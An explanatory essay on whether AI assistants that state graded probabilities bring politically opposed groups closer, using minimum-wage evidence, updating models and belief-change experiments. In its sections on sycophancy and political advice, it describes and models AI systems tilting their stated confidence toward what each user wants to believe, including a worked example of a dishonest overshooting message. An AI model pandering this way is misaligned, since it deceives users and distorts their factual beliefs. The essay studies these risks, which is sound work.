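# Whether AI expressions of graded confidence reduce belief polarization on contested questions

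## What is graded confidence, and what counts as polarization?

A *contested empirical question* is a question of fact on which political or social groups disagree. For example, whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment doesn't depend on what anyone would like to be true, yet supporters and opponents of minimum wages tend to give different answers. People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini questions of this kind.

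An AI assistant can answer this one in roughly four ways:

- It can give a flat verdict: minimum wages cost jobs, or they don't.
- It can decline to judge, on the ground that the topic is too political.
- It can list both sides: some economists find job losses, others find none.
- It can give a graded estimate with reasons: a large increase would probably cost some jobs, with perhaps a five-in-six chance, and here is what that number rests on.

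The hope is that a graded estimate lets people who disagree each move toward a probability without having to admit that the other side was right. Whether this works matters to AI developers because they need a policy for how their models handle contested questions. Several of them publish a *model specification*, a statement of how their models should behave.

The economic evidence gives some reason to prefer a graded answer here. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) collects estimates from 88 studies of the percentage change in a group's employment for each 1% that a minimum wage adds to the group's pay. The median across 72 published studies was −0.13, so a minimum wage that raises a group's pay by 10% would cut its employment by about 1.3%, which Dube and Zipperer call a fairly modest effect.

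Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reach a different conclusion. They reran a well-known analysis of 138 minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016, which had found no job losses. The original measured jobs as a share of population. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that this hides losses because population also falls after an increase, so the ratio can stay the same even when jobs decline. When they hold population constant, or use the number of jobs instead, they find significant losses.

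The argument continues. Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* compares US states that raised their minimum wage with states that kept the federal one. Restaurant pay grew about 7.7% more in the states that raised it, and restaurant employment changed by 0.3%, plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, so a 3% loss is possible. Dube also counts jobs per head of population, so the objection about population, if sound, may apply here too.

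A flat verdict in either direction therefore looks too strong. Neumark and Shirley open a working paper with several such verdicts, including Paul Krugman's 2015 statement that "there's just no evidence that raising the minimum wage costs jobs," though Krugman limited the claim to cases where the minimum wage starts as low as America's. But listing both sides without saying how well supported each is can create *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favors one.

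### Confidence, calibration and hedging

*Graded confidence* is a statement, in numbers or words, of how likely a claim is, instead of a flat yes, no or refusal. Human analysts did this long before chatbots existed, and still do. *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) did it for a bill that would have raised the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $17 an hour by 2029. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the costs of bills for Congress, ran 1,000 simulations, each with randomly drawn values for how fast wages would grow without the bill and how strongly employment responds to a higher minimum wage.

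In the office's simulations, the bill left an average of 0.7 million more people jobless in 2029, about 0.4% of the workforce. The median was lower, at 0.5 million, because a few simulations produced very large losses. The office gave a one-third chance to a loss of up to 0.5 million jobs, a one-third chance to a loss between 0.5 and 1.4 million, and a one-third chance to either a gain in jobs or a loss above 1.4 million.

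A reader can reduce this to a simpler number, the chance that the bill would eliminate at least some jobs. Half of the probability lies on the better side of the median, and a third is for losses of up to 0.5 million. That leaves about a sixth for a gain in jobs, so the chance of a loss is roughly five in six, given that the figures are rounded.

The office also gave reasons for its estimate. Higher labor costs push up prices and make machines relatively cheaper, and both effects reduce employment. But a higher minimum wage can also increase employment, because some employers have enough bargaining power to hold wages down and because low-income families spend a larger share of any extra income. Readers who doubt the estimate can look for the step they disagree with, which they could not do if the office had given only "83%."

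*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 70% to each of ten claims. If seven turn out true, its confidence matched its accuracy. If all ten are true it was underconfident, and if four are true it was overconfident. Luck alone can easily shift the count by one or two, so a serious test needs many more than ten claims. Nobody can check the calibration of a single answer. If Congress had passed the bill and employment had then risen, the estimate of five in six could still have been a good one.

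Calibration alone doesn't make confidence estimates useful, either. If half the claims on a list are true, an assistant that assigns 50% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell from those estimates which claims are true.

*Hedging* is wording that signals doubt, such as "might" or "I'm not sure", whether or not it matches the real chance of error. It is easy to confuse with calibration because both sound modest. If an assistant puts "I'm not certain, but" before twenty answers and gets nineteen right, its answers are hedged but badly calibrated, because the wording suggests much more doubt than its record warrants. An assistant that says "probably" about claims that are true a third of the time is also hedging, but it is overconfident.

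Hedges also leave readers to guess what probability the speaker has in mind. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked its panel whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states. One panelist commented that the international evidence "seems to be mixed", which doesn't tell readers how likely the panelist thought job losses were. The center partly addresses this problem by asking each economist to vote and to rate their confidence separately. Chicago Booth reported that in an older poll on a $15 minimum, nearly 40% of the panel were uncertain whether it would raise unemployment. "Uncertain" could describe both an economist who puts the chance at 35% and one who puts it at 65%, even though they disagree substantially.

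### Where the facts stop

Deciding whether Congress should pass a $17 minimum wage involves an empirical question, whether it would reduce employment, and a *value question*, which depends on what matters and how much. The Congressional Budget Office says in *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* that most low-wage workers would earn more and some families would leave poverty, but other low-wage workers would lose their jobs and their families' income would fall. Its central estimates for the 2023 bill were 0.4 million fewer people in poverty and 0.7 million more people jobless. Even with probabilities for these outcomes, people would still have to decide how many job losses to accept for a given reduction in poverty.

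People easily mix questions of fact with questions of value. "Do minimum wages hurt workers?" sounds factual, but "hurt" includes a judgment about how to weigh one worker's raise against another's lost job. Values also affect how much evidence people ask for. Someone who thinks unemployment is far worse than low pay may oppose an increase if there is a 30% chance of serious job losses, while someone with the opposite priorities may accept an 80% chance.

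So two people can accept the same estimate and still disagree about the policy. When the 2023 report came out, for example, Representative Bobby Scott said it clearly showed that benefits for workers "far outweigh the potential costs" (Committee on Education and the Workforce Democrats release, *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty*, 2023). *Four ways a $17 minimum wage would add insult to injury*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, used the same report to argue that the increase would make struggling households worse off.

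Each side of a debate can also pick the part of an estimate it likes. Restaurant Business, a trade magazine, covered the reaction to the budget office's earlier analysis of a $15 minimum wage. A worker representing the campaign for the increase said the report confirmed "what we already knew". The National Restaurant Association pointed to a one-third chance that losses could reach 2.7 million jobs. A graded estimate gives motivated readers more to choose from than a single figure does, though ordinary users may read a range more fairly than these advocates did.

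### Three things people call polarization

*Issue polarization* is how far apart people's positions on an issue are. Researchers measure it by the overall spread of positions or by the *partisan gap*, the difference between the average positions of two political groups. *Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Two voters could agree about the minimum wage and still despise each other, so a finding about one kind of polarization doesn't establish the same for the other.

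Different measures of issue polarization can also give conflicting results. Suppose two parties have two members each, and all four people rate how strongly they believe that minimum wages reduce employment, on a scale from 0 to 10. Then they all talk to an assistant and answer again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 7 and 7 | 9 and 4 |
| Party B | 3 and 3 | 6 and 1 |
| Partisan gap | 4 | 3 |
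| Standard deviation of all four | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Party A's average drops from 7 to 6.5 and Party B's rises from 3 to 3.5, so the partisan gap narrows. But the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically sit from the overall average, goes up by almost half. Its square, the variance, is the sum of the variance between the parties and the variance within them. These are 4 and 0 before the conversation, and 2.25 and 6.25 afterward. All of the extra spread therefore comes from members of the same party moving apart. Two people now hold more extreme views than anyone did at the start.

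A researcher could correctly call this depolarization by reporting only the gap, or polarization by reporting only the spread. The gap is the better measure if the concern is that parties can't agree on facts, and the spread is better if the concern is that people are drifting to the extremes.

Accuracy is another separate outcome. Suppose a claim is true, and one group gives it an 80% chance while the other gives it 30%. If an assistant persuades both groups that the chance is 20%, the 50-point gap disappears, but both groups are further from the truth. The gap can also grow while both groups become more accurate. Suppose two groups start at 60% and 50% on a true claim, see good evidence, and end at 95% and 60%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 35. Anyone who wants an assistant to reduce polarization has to decide what to do about cases like this second one.

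### How many people ask

Many people look things up this way, and the number is growing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024 (under a somewhat different question), and that 24% use them daily. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42% of all adults. It may matter as much that 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, according to another 2026 Pew figure. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% saw such summaries at least sometimes by later in the year.

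Openly political use is much rarer. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, and that 65% never did. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in October, weeks before the midterm elections, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about them. None of these surveys measured how often people ask about contested empirical questions. People could easily ask about minimum wages while looking for information they wouldn't describe as news or politics, so the share who ask such questions might be well above 8%.

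An assistant can directly bring two camps together only if both use it. Encouragingly, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in the full write-up of the February survey, report that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents who lean toward each party. The difference is well inside the margin of error.

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that chatbots draw people who would otherwise scroll social media toward better sources and away from the polarizing fringe. That could be true even if assistants never expressed degrees of confidence, so the narrower claim that graded confidence reduces polarization needs its own evidence.

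### Four links

A stated probability can reduce polarization only if four conditions hold in turn. Few experiments both vary an assistant's stated confidence and measure polarization, so most of the evidence bears on individual conditions.

1. The model's estimate is sound. It should be well calibrated, and it should not depend on who is asking. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear, would be especially damaging here, because the two camps would receive two different numbers and have nothing in common to move toward. And if the estimate is simply wrong, success at the remaining links leads both camps into the same error.

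2. Users understand it. Someone who hears that there is a five-in-six chance of job losses might take it to mean that five in six low-wage workers will lose their jobs, or might round it up to a certainty.

3. Users trust it enough to use it. The *trust weight* is the share of influence a person gives a source's estimate relative to their own prior belief. It has to be above zero in both camps. Say one user puts the chance of job losses at 95%, another puts it at 20%, and the assistant says 83%. If only the first user listens, the gap of 75 points can shrink by 12 at most, since nearly all of the distance lies on the other side.

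4. Both sides move closer. People can say that they understand and trust an answer and then leave their beliefs where they were. They can also show a *backfire effect*, a change of belief away from the evidence or message they have just received. A measurement of trust can't rule out either one. For that, researchers have to record what people on both sides believe before and after they see the estimate, and compare the distance between them.

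## Why might a stated probability bring opposed groups closer together?

Suppose opponents of a $17 minimum wage put the chance that it would cost jobs at 90%, and supporters put it at 20%. Both groups ask an AI assistant. The simplest model of what happens next is weighted averaging, in which each person ends up somewhere between their old belief and the answer:

new belief = (1 − w) × prior + w × the AI's estimate

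The *prior* is what the person believed before asking, and w is their trust weight, a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose w is 0.3 in both groups. If the assistant answers 70%, opponents drop to 84% and supporters rise to 35%, so the gap falls from 70 points to 49. If it answers flatly that the increase will lead to job losses, which counts as 100%, opponents rise to 93% and supporters to 44%, so the gap is again 49 points.

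Both groups add the same amount, 0.3 times the AI's estimate, so that amount cancels when we subtract one group's belief from the other's, leaving 0.7 times the original gap. If both groups trust the assistant equally, the gap therefore shrinks by 30% whether the assistant says 70%, 100% or 3%. Graded confidence would still affect whether the groups end up near the truth, but it would bring them no closer together than a claim of certainty would.

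Unequal trust changes this:

| Who listens | AI's answer | Opponents end at | Supporters end at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, w = 0.3 | 100% | 93% | 44% | 49 |
| Both, w = 0.3 | 70% | 84% | 35% | 49 |
| Only opponents, w = 0.5 | 100% | 95% | 20% | 75 |
| Only opponents, w = 0.5 | 70% | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Only supporters, w = 0.5 | 100% | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Only supporters, w = 0.5 | 70% | 90% | 45% | 45 |

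If only opponents listen, a flat verdict makes them more extreme and widens the gap to 75 points, while an estimate of 70% narrows it to 60. But if only supporters listen, the flat verdict narrows the gap more because it moves them further. Graded confidence therefore has the advantage when the listeners already lean toward the answer. That case seems more likely, since people more easily trust a source that agrees with them, but the formula can't show whether it is.

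A graded estimate could bring the groups closer in two ways. It may make the two groups' trust in the AI more equal, if supporters who would dismiss a flat verdict give some weight to an estimate of 70%. It may also fall between the two groups' prior beliefs, so that anyone in either group who gives it weight moves toward the other side.

An honest probability falls between the two groups' priors only when the evidence supports a number in that range. If the evidence justified 98%, opponents who listened would move further away from supporters. An assistant can't simply pick the number that narrows the gap most, because a wrong number can narrow it too. The hope is that honest numbers often narrow it anyway.

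### Where the trust weight comes from

In many models of advice, people give a source more weight the more precise they think it is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a theoretical paper about people who get a second opinion from a chatbot, uses this rule. If a person's uncertainty and the AI's errors both follow a bell curve, the weight w that the person gives the AI's advice is the variance of their own belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance they expect in the AI's errors. When the two variances are equal, w is 0.5. If the person is surer of their belief, with a quarter of the AI's variance, w falls to 0.2. Strongly convinced people therefore barely move, even when they have no bias against the assistant.

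Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, add sycophancy to this model. Their AI receives an honest signal about the truth, then shifts its message toward each user's existing leaning. Users have a rough idea of how sycophantic AIs are, and subtract the shift they expect.

In the minimum-wage example, suppose the assistant's real estimate is 70%, but it tells opponents 80% and supporters 60%. With w at 0.3, users who take these answers at face value end at 87% and 32%, a gap of 55 points. Users who expect the 10-point tilt correct for it and end up 49 points apart, as they would if the assistant had been honest. Even without that correction, the gap widens only if the assistant's two answers are more than 70 points apart, which was the groups' starting gap. Unpredictable sycophancy does more damage, because users treat it as noise and trust every answer less.

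The experiment in the same paper fits this fairly well. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make choices in tasks such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but people with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite. Telling the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most of the convergence, but did not leave the two sides significantly further apart than without a chat. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as the model predicts if experience teaches users to discount flattery. However, the experiment mostly concerned personal and economic decisions, not disputed political facts, and it didn't vary how confident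 the chatbot sounded.

### The answer as evidence

Weighted averaging treats the AI's number as a place to move toward. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for learning from evidence, treats the answer as a clue. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 90% is odds of 9, and a belief of 20% is odds of 1/4. Then:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

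The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant rates a long list of claims, half of them true. Among the claims it rates at 75%, three are true for every one that is false. A rating of 75% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a rating of 25% has a ratio of 1/3.

If the AI states a probability of 75%, the opponents' odds rise from 9 to 27, which is a probability of about 96%, and the supporters' odds rise from 1/4 to 3/4, or about 43%. If the AI states 25%, the opponents' probability falls to 75% and the supporters' falls to about 8%.

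In percentage points, the gap shrinks in both cases, from 70 to about 54 in the first and to 67 in the second. But the opponents' odds are 36 times as high as the supporters' both before and after, because both groups multiplied their odds by the same number. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, which turns multiplication into addition. On that scale, the evidence moves both groups the same distance in the same direction, so the gap stays at about 3.6 whatever the assistant says.

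The gap in percentages shrinks because the same change in odds moves a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100. Tripling the odds adds only 6 points to a belief of 90%, but 23 points to a belief of 20%. The same effect can also widen the gap. If two groups start at 96% and 43% and both see evidence that divides their odds by three, they fall to 90% and 20%, and the gap grows from about 54 points to 70, though neither group has reasoned badly. An experimenter who measures beliefs in percentages could call this polarization, while one who uses log-odds would find no change in the gap.

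Enough shared evidence eventually brings the two groups' percentages close together. Four independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would take opponents to 99.9% and supporters to 95%. Asking the same assistant four times would not provide four independent clues.

The two models make opposite predictions about opponents who start at 90% and hear the assistant say 75%. Averaging pulls them down, while Bayes' rule pushes them up. Either can be reasonable. If the assistant has already considered everything the opponents know, and more, its 75% summarizes the evidence better than their 90% does, and they should come down. If they have independent evidence that the assistant lacks, its 75% is one more reason to believe the claim. So an estimate between the priors draws both sides inward only if both see it as a judgment on all the evidence, including their own. Giving reasons along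 with the number might help, since users could check whether the assistant considered what they had in mind.

### How rational people can move apart

So far both groups have agreed on what the answer means. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that if two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, they share a likelihood ratio and have to move in the same direction. One can't rationally move up while the other moves down, whether that would bring them closer together or further apart. Both outcomes become possible when people disagree about some third factor that affects what the evidence means. The conditions that allow a single estimate to pull both sides inward therefore also allow it to push them apart.

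Their main example is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Psychologists usually attribute this to bias, but Jern and colleagues offer another possibility. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob's numbers are the reverse. Both assume that when the expert consensus is right, a study's result is correct 90% of the time, and that when the consensus is wrong, researchers' bias makes results no more accurate than a coin toss.

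Now they see the two conflicting studies. Conflicting results are more likely if research in the field is unreliable, and each of them thinks it is unreliable if the consensus is wrong. Alice suspects that the consensus wrongly denies deterrence, so the conflict supports her view, and her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%. By the same reasoning, Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

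Something similar could happen with an AI's answer. Suppose opponents of the minimum wage trust the assistant and give "75%" a likelihood ratio of 3. Supporters suspect that its developer built it to exaggerate job losses. They reason that if the increase would cost jobs, such an assistant would usually say so outright, and would say "75%" only 20% of the time. If the increase wouldn't cost jobs, it would say "75%" 60% of the time, because a stronger claim would be too easy to refute. Supporters therefore give the answer a ratio of 1/3, which makes it evidence against job losses. Opponents' confidence that the increase would cost jobs rises to 96%, supporters' falls to 8%, and the gap grows from 70 points to almost 90.

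Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment can't rule this out, not that it happened. They also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, and among the model structures that allow divergence, it occurred in 5% to 12% of trials. Those percentages describe random models, not people, but they suggest that rational divergence is neither extremely rare nor the usual result.

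Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that explanations like this one are incomplete, because people can often predict which way their own views will shift. A student who leaves for a liberal university in a liberal city, for example, can expect to become more liberal. On the standard Bayesian account this is irrational, because anyone who rationally expects to be more confident after seeing better evidence should be more confident already.

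Dorst's solution is ambiguous evidence, which is evidence that people can't be sure how to interpret. For example, someone might have seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make a word. She starts out 50% confident that it can. If she spots "planet", she can be certain. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed an obvious one. In Dorst's version, there is a one-quarter chance that she finds a word and her confidence goes to 100%. There is also a one-quarter chance that a word exists but she misses it, in which case faint hints should raise her confidence to two-thirds. Half the time there is no word, and her confidence should drop to one-third. Her average confidence afterward is about 58%. She can expect every outcome to make her more accurate, but she can also expect her confidence to rise, because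 success is easier to recognize than failure. Over a long series of such steps, two people who search in different ways can end up with very different beliefs.

One objection is that failing to find a word is itself information. Someone who updated only on that failure would lower their confidence to one-third whether or not a word existed, and average confidence would stay at 50%. Dorst replies that people should also respond to hints they can't identify with certainty. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a forum post, defends the orthodox view against Dorst.

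If ambiguity does drive groups apart, a stated probability might help by making it clearer what messy evidence supports overall, which has little to do with averaging. Dorst notes that biased reading of evidence often disappears when the evidence is easier to interpret. But Dorst also argues that a speaker can shift people predictably by making the evidence for one side clearer than for the other. An assistant that explained in detail how higher labor costs reduce hiring, then mentioned employers' bargaining power in half a sentence, could shift people this way even if its 83% were perfectly calibrated.

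### Too far away, or too unsure

*Bounded-confidence* models replace gradual trust with a cutoff. People average in opinions that are close enough to their own and ignore the rest. Suppose opponents start at 90% and supporters at 20%, and both groups move 30% of the way (w = 0.3) toward any answer within 60 points of their prior. A flat 100% is 80 points from the supporters, so only opponents respond, and the gap grows from 70 points to 73. An estimate of 70% is within range of both groups, so both respond and the gap shrinks to 49 points.

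Whether a stated probability influences both groups depends heavily on the cutoff. If people ignore any estimate more than 40 points from their own, supporters would ignore an answer of 70%, and only an answer between 50% and 60% would reach both groups. To reach both, an assistant would have to answer within that range whatever the evidence showed, which would be false balance.

Dorst lists the best-known model in which people ignore distant views, Hegselmann and Krause's from 2002, among those in which people can expect their updates to make them less accurate. But a mild version of this behavior can be rational. In a second account of the death-penalty experiment, Jern and colleagues assume that studies occasionally produce wildly wrong results. Someone who thinks deterrence is strong then has good reason to treat a study that finds almost none as a fluke. In their calculation, conflicting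 studies would move Alice from 80% to about 85% and Bob from 20% to about 15%.

Graded confidence could backfire because people often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. The heuristic is sensible when confident speakers are right more often, and it predicts that expressing doubt weakens a message. Suppose both groups give a flat verdict a w of 0.5, but give "70%" a w of only 0.2 because it sounds unsure. The verdict moves opponents to 95% and supporters to 60%, leaving a gap of 35 points. The estimate leaves a gap of 56 points, even though it falls between the priors.

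An assistant's "70%" can express two kinds of doubt. The assistant may have excellent evidence that the chance is close to 70%, or it may be guessing. Only guessing is a reason to give the estimate less weight, but a listener who relies on how sure the assistant sounds will give it less weight in both cases. Experiments that vary an AI's stated confidence can measure how much less.

The penalty might not be the same for everyone. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) models experts who repeatedly advise a public that is unsure whether they are biased. Citizens take consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign that the expert doesn't know much. The model covers changes of mind, not stated probabilities, but expressing doubt could have similar effects. It might reassure people who suspect an assistant of bias, while making people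 who already trust it think less of its competence. If "70%" moved opponents' trust weight from 0.5 to 0.4 and supporters' from 0 to 0.2, the groups would end at 82% and 30%. That gap of 52 points would be smaller than the 60 points if both weights had stayed the same, even though opponents would trust the assistant less.

All of these models follow one belief at a time. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019) follows opinions on several topics at once and finds that persuasion campaigns that exploit the links between topics strengthen those links and increase polarization as a side effect. A supporter who accepts the 70% estimate on job losses might therefore still end up further from opponents on other questions, if the answer makes the minimum wage seem more closely linked to them.

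### When the answer depends on who is asking

Everything above except Conlon and Schwardmann's model assumes that both groups are given the same probability. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, drop that assumption. In their model, an AI has more information than the user about a fact relevant to the user's choices. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to be true.

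Egorov and Sonin find that distortion by such an AI matters most when what people believe conflicts with what they would prefer to believe. When the two agree, the AI has less to gain from tilting its answers, and its advice is more informative. The echo chamber, in which the AI tells people what they already believe, is the usual worry but the milder case. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Egorov says that people torn in this way, especially if they are unsure of the truth, are probably the most likely to ask an AI, and that these situations can produce extreme messages.

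A toy calculation, much simpler than their model, shows how that can happen. Suppose the AI's honest estimate is 70%, and a supporter of the minimum wage starts at 20% and averages that belief with the AI's message, using w = 0.5. The AI chooses its message to minimize the squared distance between the message and its honest estimate, plus twice the squared distance between the supporter's new belief and the belief the supporter would like to have.

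If the supporter would like to go on believing 20%, the best message is about 53%, a compromise between the AI's honest estimate and the supporter's view. This message is dishonest but not extreme, and it still moves the supporter to 37%. If the supporter would prefer to believe 60%, perhaps because job losses would justify a vote they already want to cast, the best message is 80%, which is higher than both the AI's estimate and the belief the supporter wants. It has to overshoot because the supporter's old belief pulls the result back down, in this case to 50%. When a user already holds the belief they prefer, the best message never has to go outside the range between the honest estimate and the user's view.

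The tilt also makes the answers less informative. In this calculation, raising the AI's honest estimate by 30 points raises its message by only 20. Egorov and Sonin find that even sophisticated users, who anticipate the political tilt and subtract the predictable part, learn less because the messages respond less to the facts. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, by contrast, a predictable tilt does not harm sophisticated users. Users who underestimate the AI's incentive fare worst. They mistake accommodation for information, so their political preferences influence their factual beliefs, and groups with different preferences polarize.

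Several things would weaken the result. If accuracy were the AI's only objective, it would have no reason to slant its answers. Better-informed users get less slanted and more informative advice. Making users more sophisticated is a less reliable remedy, because Egorov and Sonin show that it can improve how people interpret messages while making the messages themselves worse. And if the AI knew nothing about the user's politics, it couldn't tailor its answer to them, although people reveal a lot in a long conversation.

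Real assistants may or may not have such an objective, but they could acquire something like it without anyone intending it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment in which researchers trained models on an even mix of preferences from Democrats and Republicans, with each user's party labeled. Such training lets a model learn to tailor its answers to the user's party instead of moving toward either side overall. An audit, *AI Pandering*, found that chatbots already express different levels of confidence in identical factual claims depending on the user's apparent ideology.

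Graded confidence could make this problem better or worse. An AI that moves from 70% to 80% to please someone is much subtler than one that switches from "no" to "yes", and a single user would never notice. But numbers are easy to compare across users, so researchers can measure the shift more easily. Egorov and Sonin propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Researchers tell the AI what a user believes and what the user would prefer, vary the two independently, and use the changes in its advice to work out how strongly it responds to the facts.

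## Do people change their minds when an AI contradicts them, or dig in?

In theory, two people can hear the same answer and move in opposite directions. Psychologists had run many experiments on how often this happens before chatbots existed. If contradiction usually made people surer that they were right, an assistant that told opponents of the minimum wage that a claim they believed was 30% likely to be true would push them further from everyone else, even if the 30% was perfectly calibrated.

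### The backfire effect

The worry that people dig in when contradicted goes back to a 1979 experiment on the death penalty, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. The experiment had 48 student participants, and both supporters and opponents reported that their views had become more extreme. The researchers relied on these reports instead of comparing ratings from before and after, and someone who has just read an irritating study may feel more convinced even if their view hasn't changed.

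Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Students read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion of 2003, and some versions included a correction. In 2005, conservatives who saw the correction believed the false claim more strongly. But in 2006 the correction worked on conservatives, as a later study, *Processing political misinformation*, points out. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime, which may be right.

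The idea still became a focus of fact-checking research, according to *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, and larger studies tested it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose polarized issues where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that caused it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) also found no backfire in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which reports three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. *Processing political misinformation* reports two more experiments in which belief in false claims stayed below its starting level after an explanation.

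A related theory holds that repeating a myth to debunk it makes the myth more familiar, and therefore easier to believe. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a replication of a 2017 study that had seemed to show this effect. The replication measured each belief with several questions instead of one, repeated them a week later, and did not find the effect.

The number of questions matters because a person's answer to a single question varies from one time to the next. Someone whose usual answer is 60 out of 100 might say 50 the first time, read a correction, and then say 60. The correction would seem to have backfired even though the person's view hadn't changed. In a large sample these random shifts mostly cancel out, but a group of thirty conservatives in a student sample can easily show a backfire by chance. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the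 Environment* reports that Swire-Thompson and colleagues raised this objection in 2020, after noticing that most studies that found backfire relied on single questions. They also suspected that some participants had guessed what the researchers were looking for.

*Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* lists several studies that did find backfire, mostly on climate change. In one, Republicans became less supportive of climate policies after learning how climate change might harm people's health. In another, information about the scientific consensus backfired among strong supporters of unregulated markets. These groups are narrow, and differences in who took part may partly explain the mixed results.

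Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*. They paid Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that shift could easily be due to chance.

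I wouldn't dismiss this result, because a month of real social media use is closer to ordinary life than a ten-minute survey.

But the account relayed partisan messages and could not respond to anyone. The experiment therefore tested exposure to political opponents more than exposure to evidence. An assistant that sounded like the other party might produce the same reaction.

Nyhan later concluded in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021) that corrections rarely backfire. They usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate, but the improvement fades, and politicians and media outlets keep repeating the false claims.

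### Moving the same way and staying apart

Even if nobody digs in, opposed groups may not get any closer. Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people on both sides of an issue usually respond to information by moving in the same direction by similar amounts, a pattern called *parallel updating*.

Suppose opponents and supporters of the $17 minimum wage, again starting at 90% and 20%, see new evidence that it wouldn't cost jobs. These are four of the possible results:

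| Response | Opponents | Supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move, opponents further | 75% | 15% | 60 |
| Parallel updating | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| Only supporters move | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Opponents backfire | 95% | 10% | 85 |

Parallel updating is rational here. Bayes' rule gives exactly these numbers if both groups treat the evidence as 2.25 times more likely when the increase wouldn't cost jobs than when it would. The gap also widens when only supporters move, even though nobody has moved away from the evidence. An experiment can therefore rule out backfire without showing whether the groups end up closer together.

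### Bots with instructions to persuade

In most experiments on AI and belief change, researchers told the chatbot to persuade people and did not ask it to state graded confidence. These experiments test whether people change their minds when an AI contradicts them, but not whether a stated probability would have that effect.

The best-known study is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with the model about something else. Belief in the chosen theory fell by 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. People who already distrust official accounts are probably the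 group most likely to dig in when contradicted.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) then tested whether this works when there is little evidence to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports two experiments, one run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first had 789 participants, of whom 472 held a conspiratorial belief about the event. The second had 1,982, including 1,042 believers. The researchers assigned half of the participants to talk with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, a quarter to read a list of 15 facts about the event, and a quarter to debate a chatbot about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

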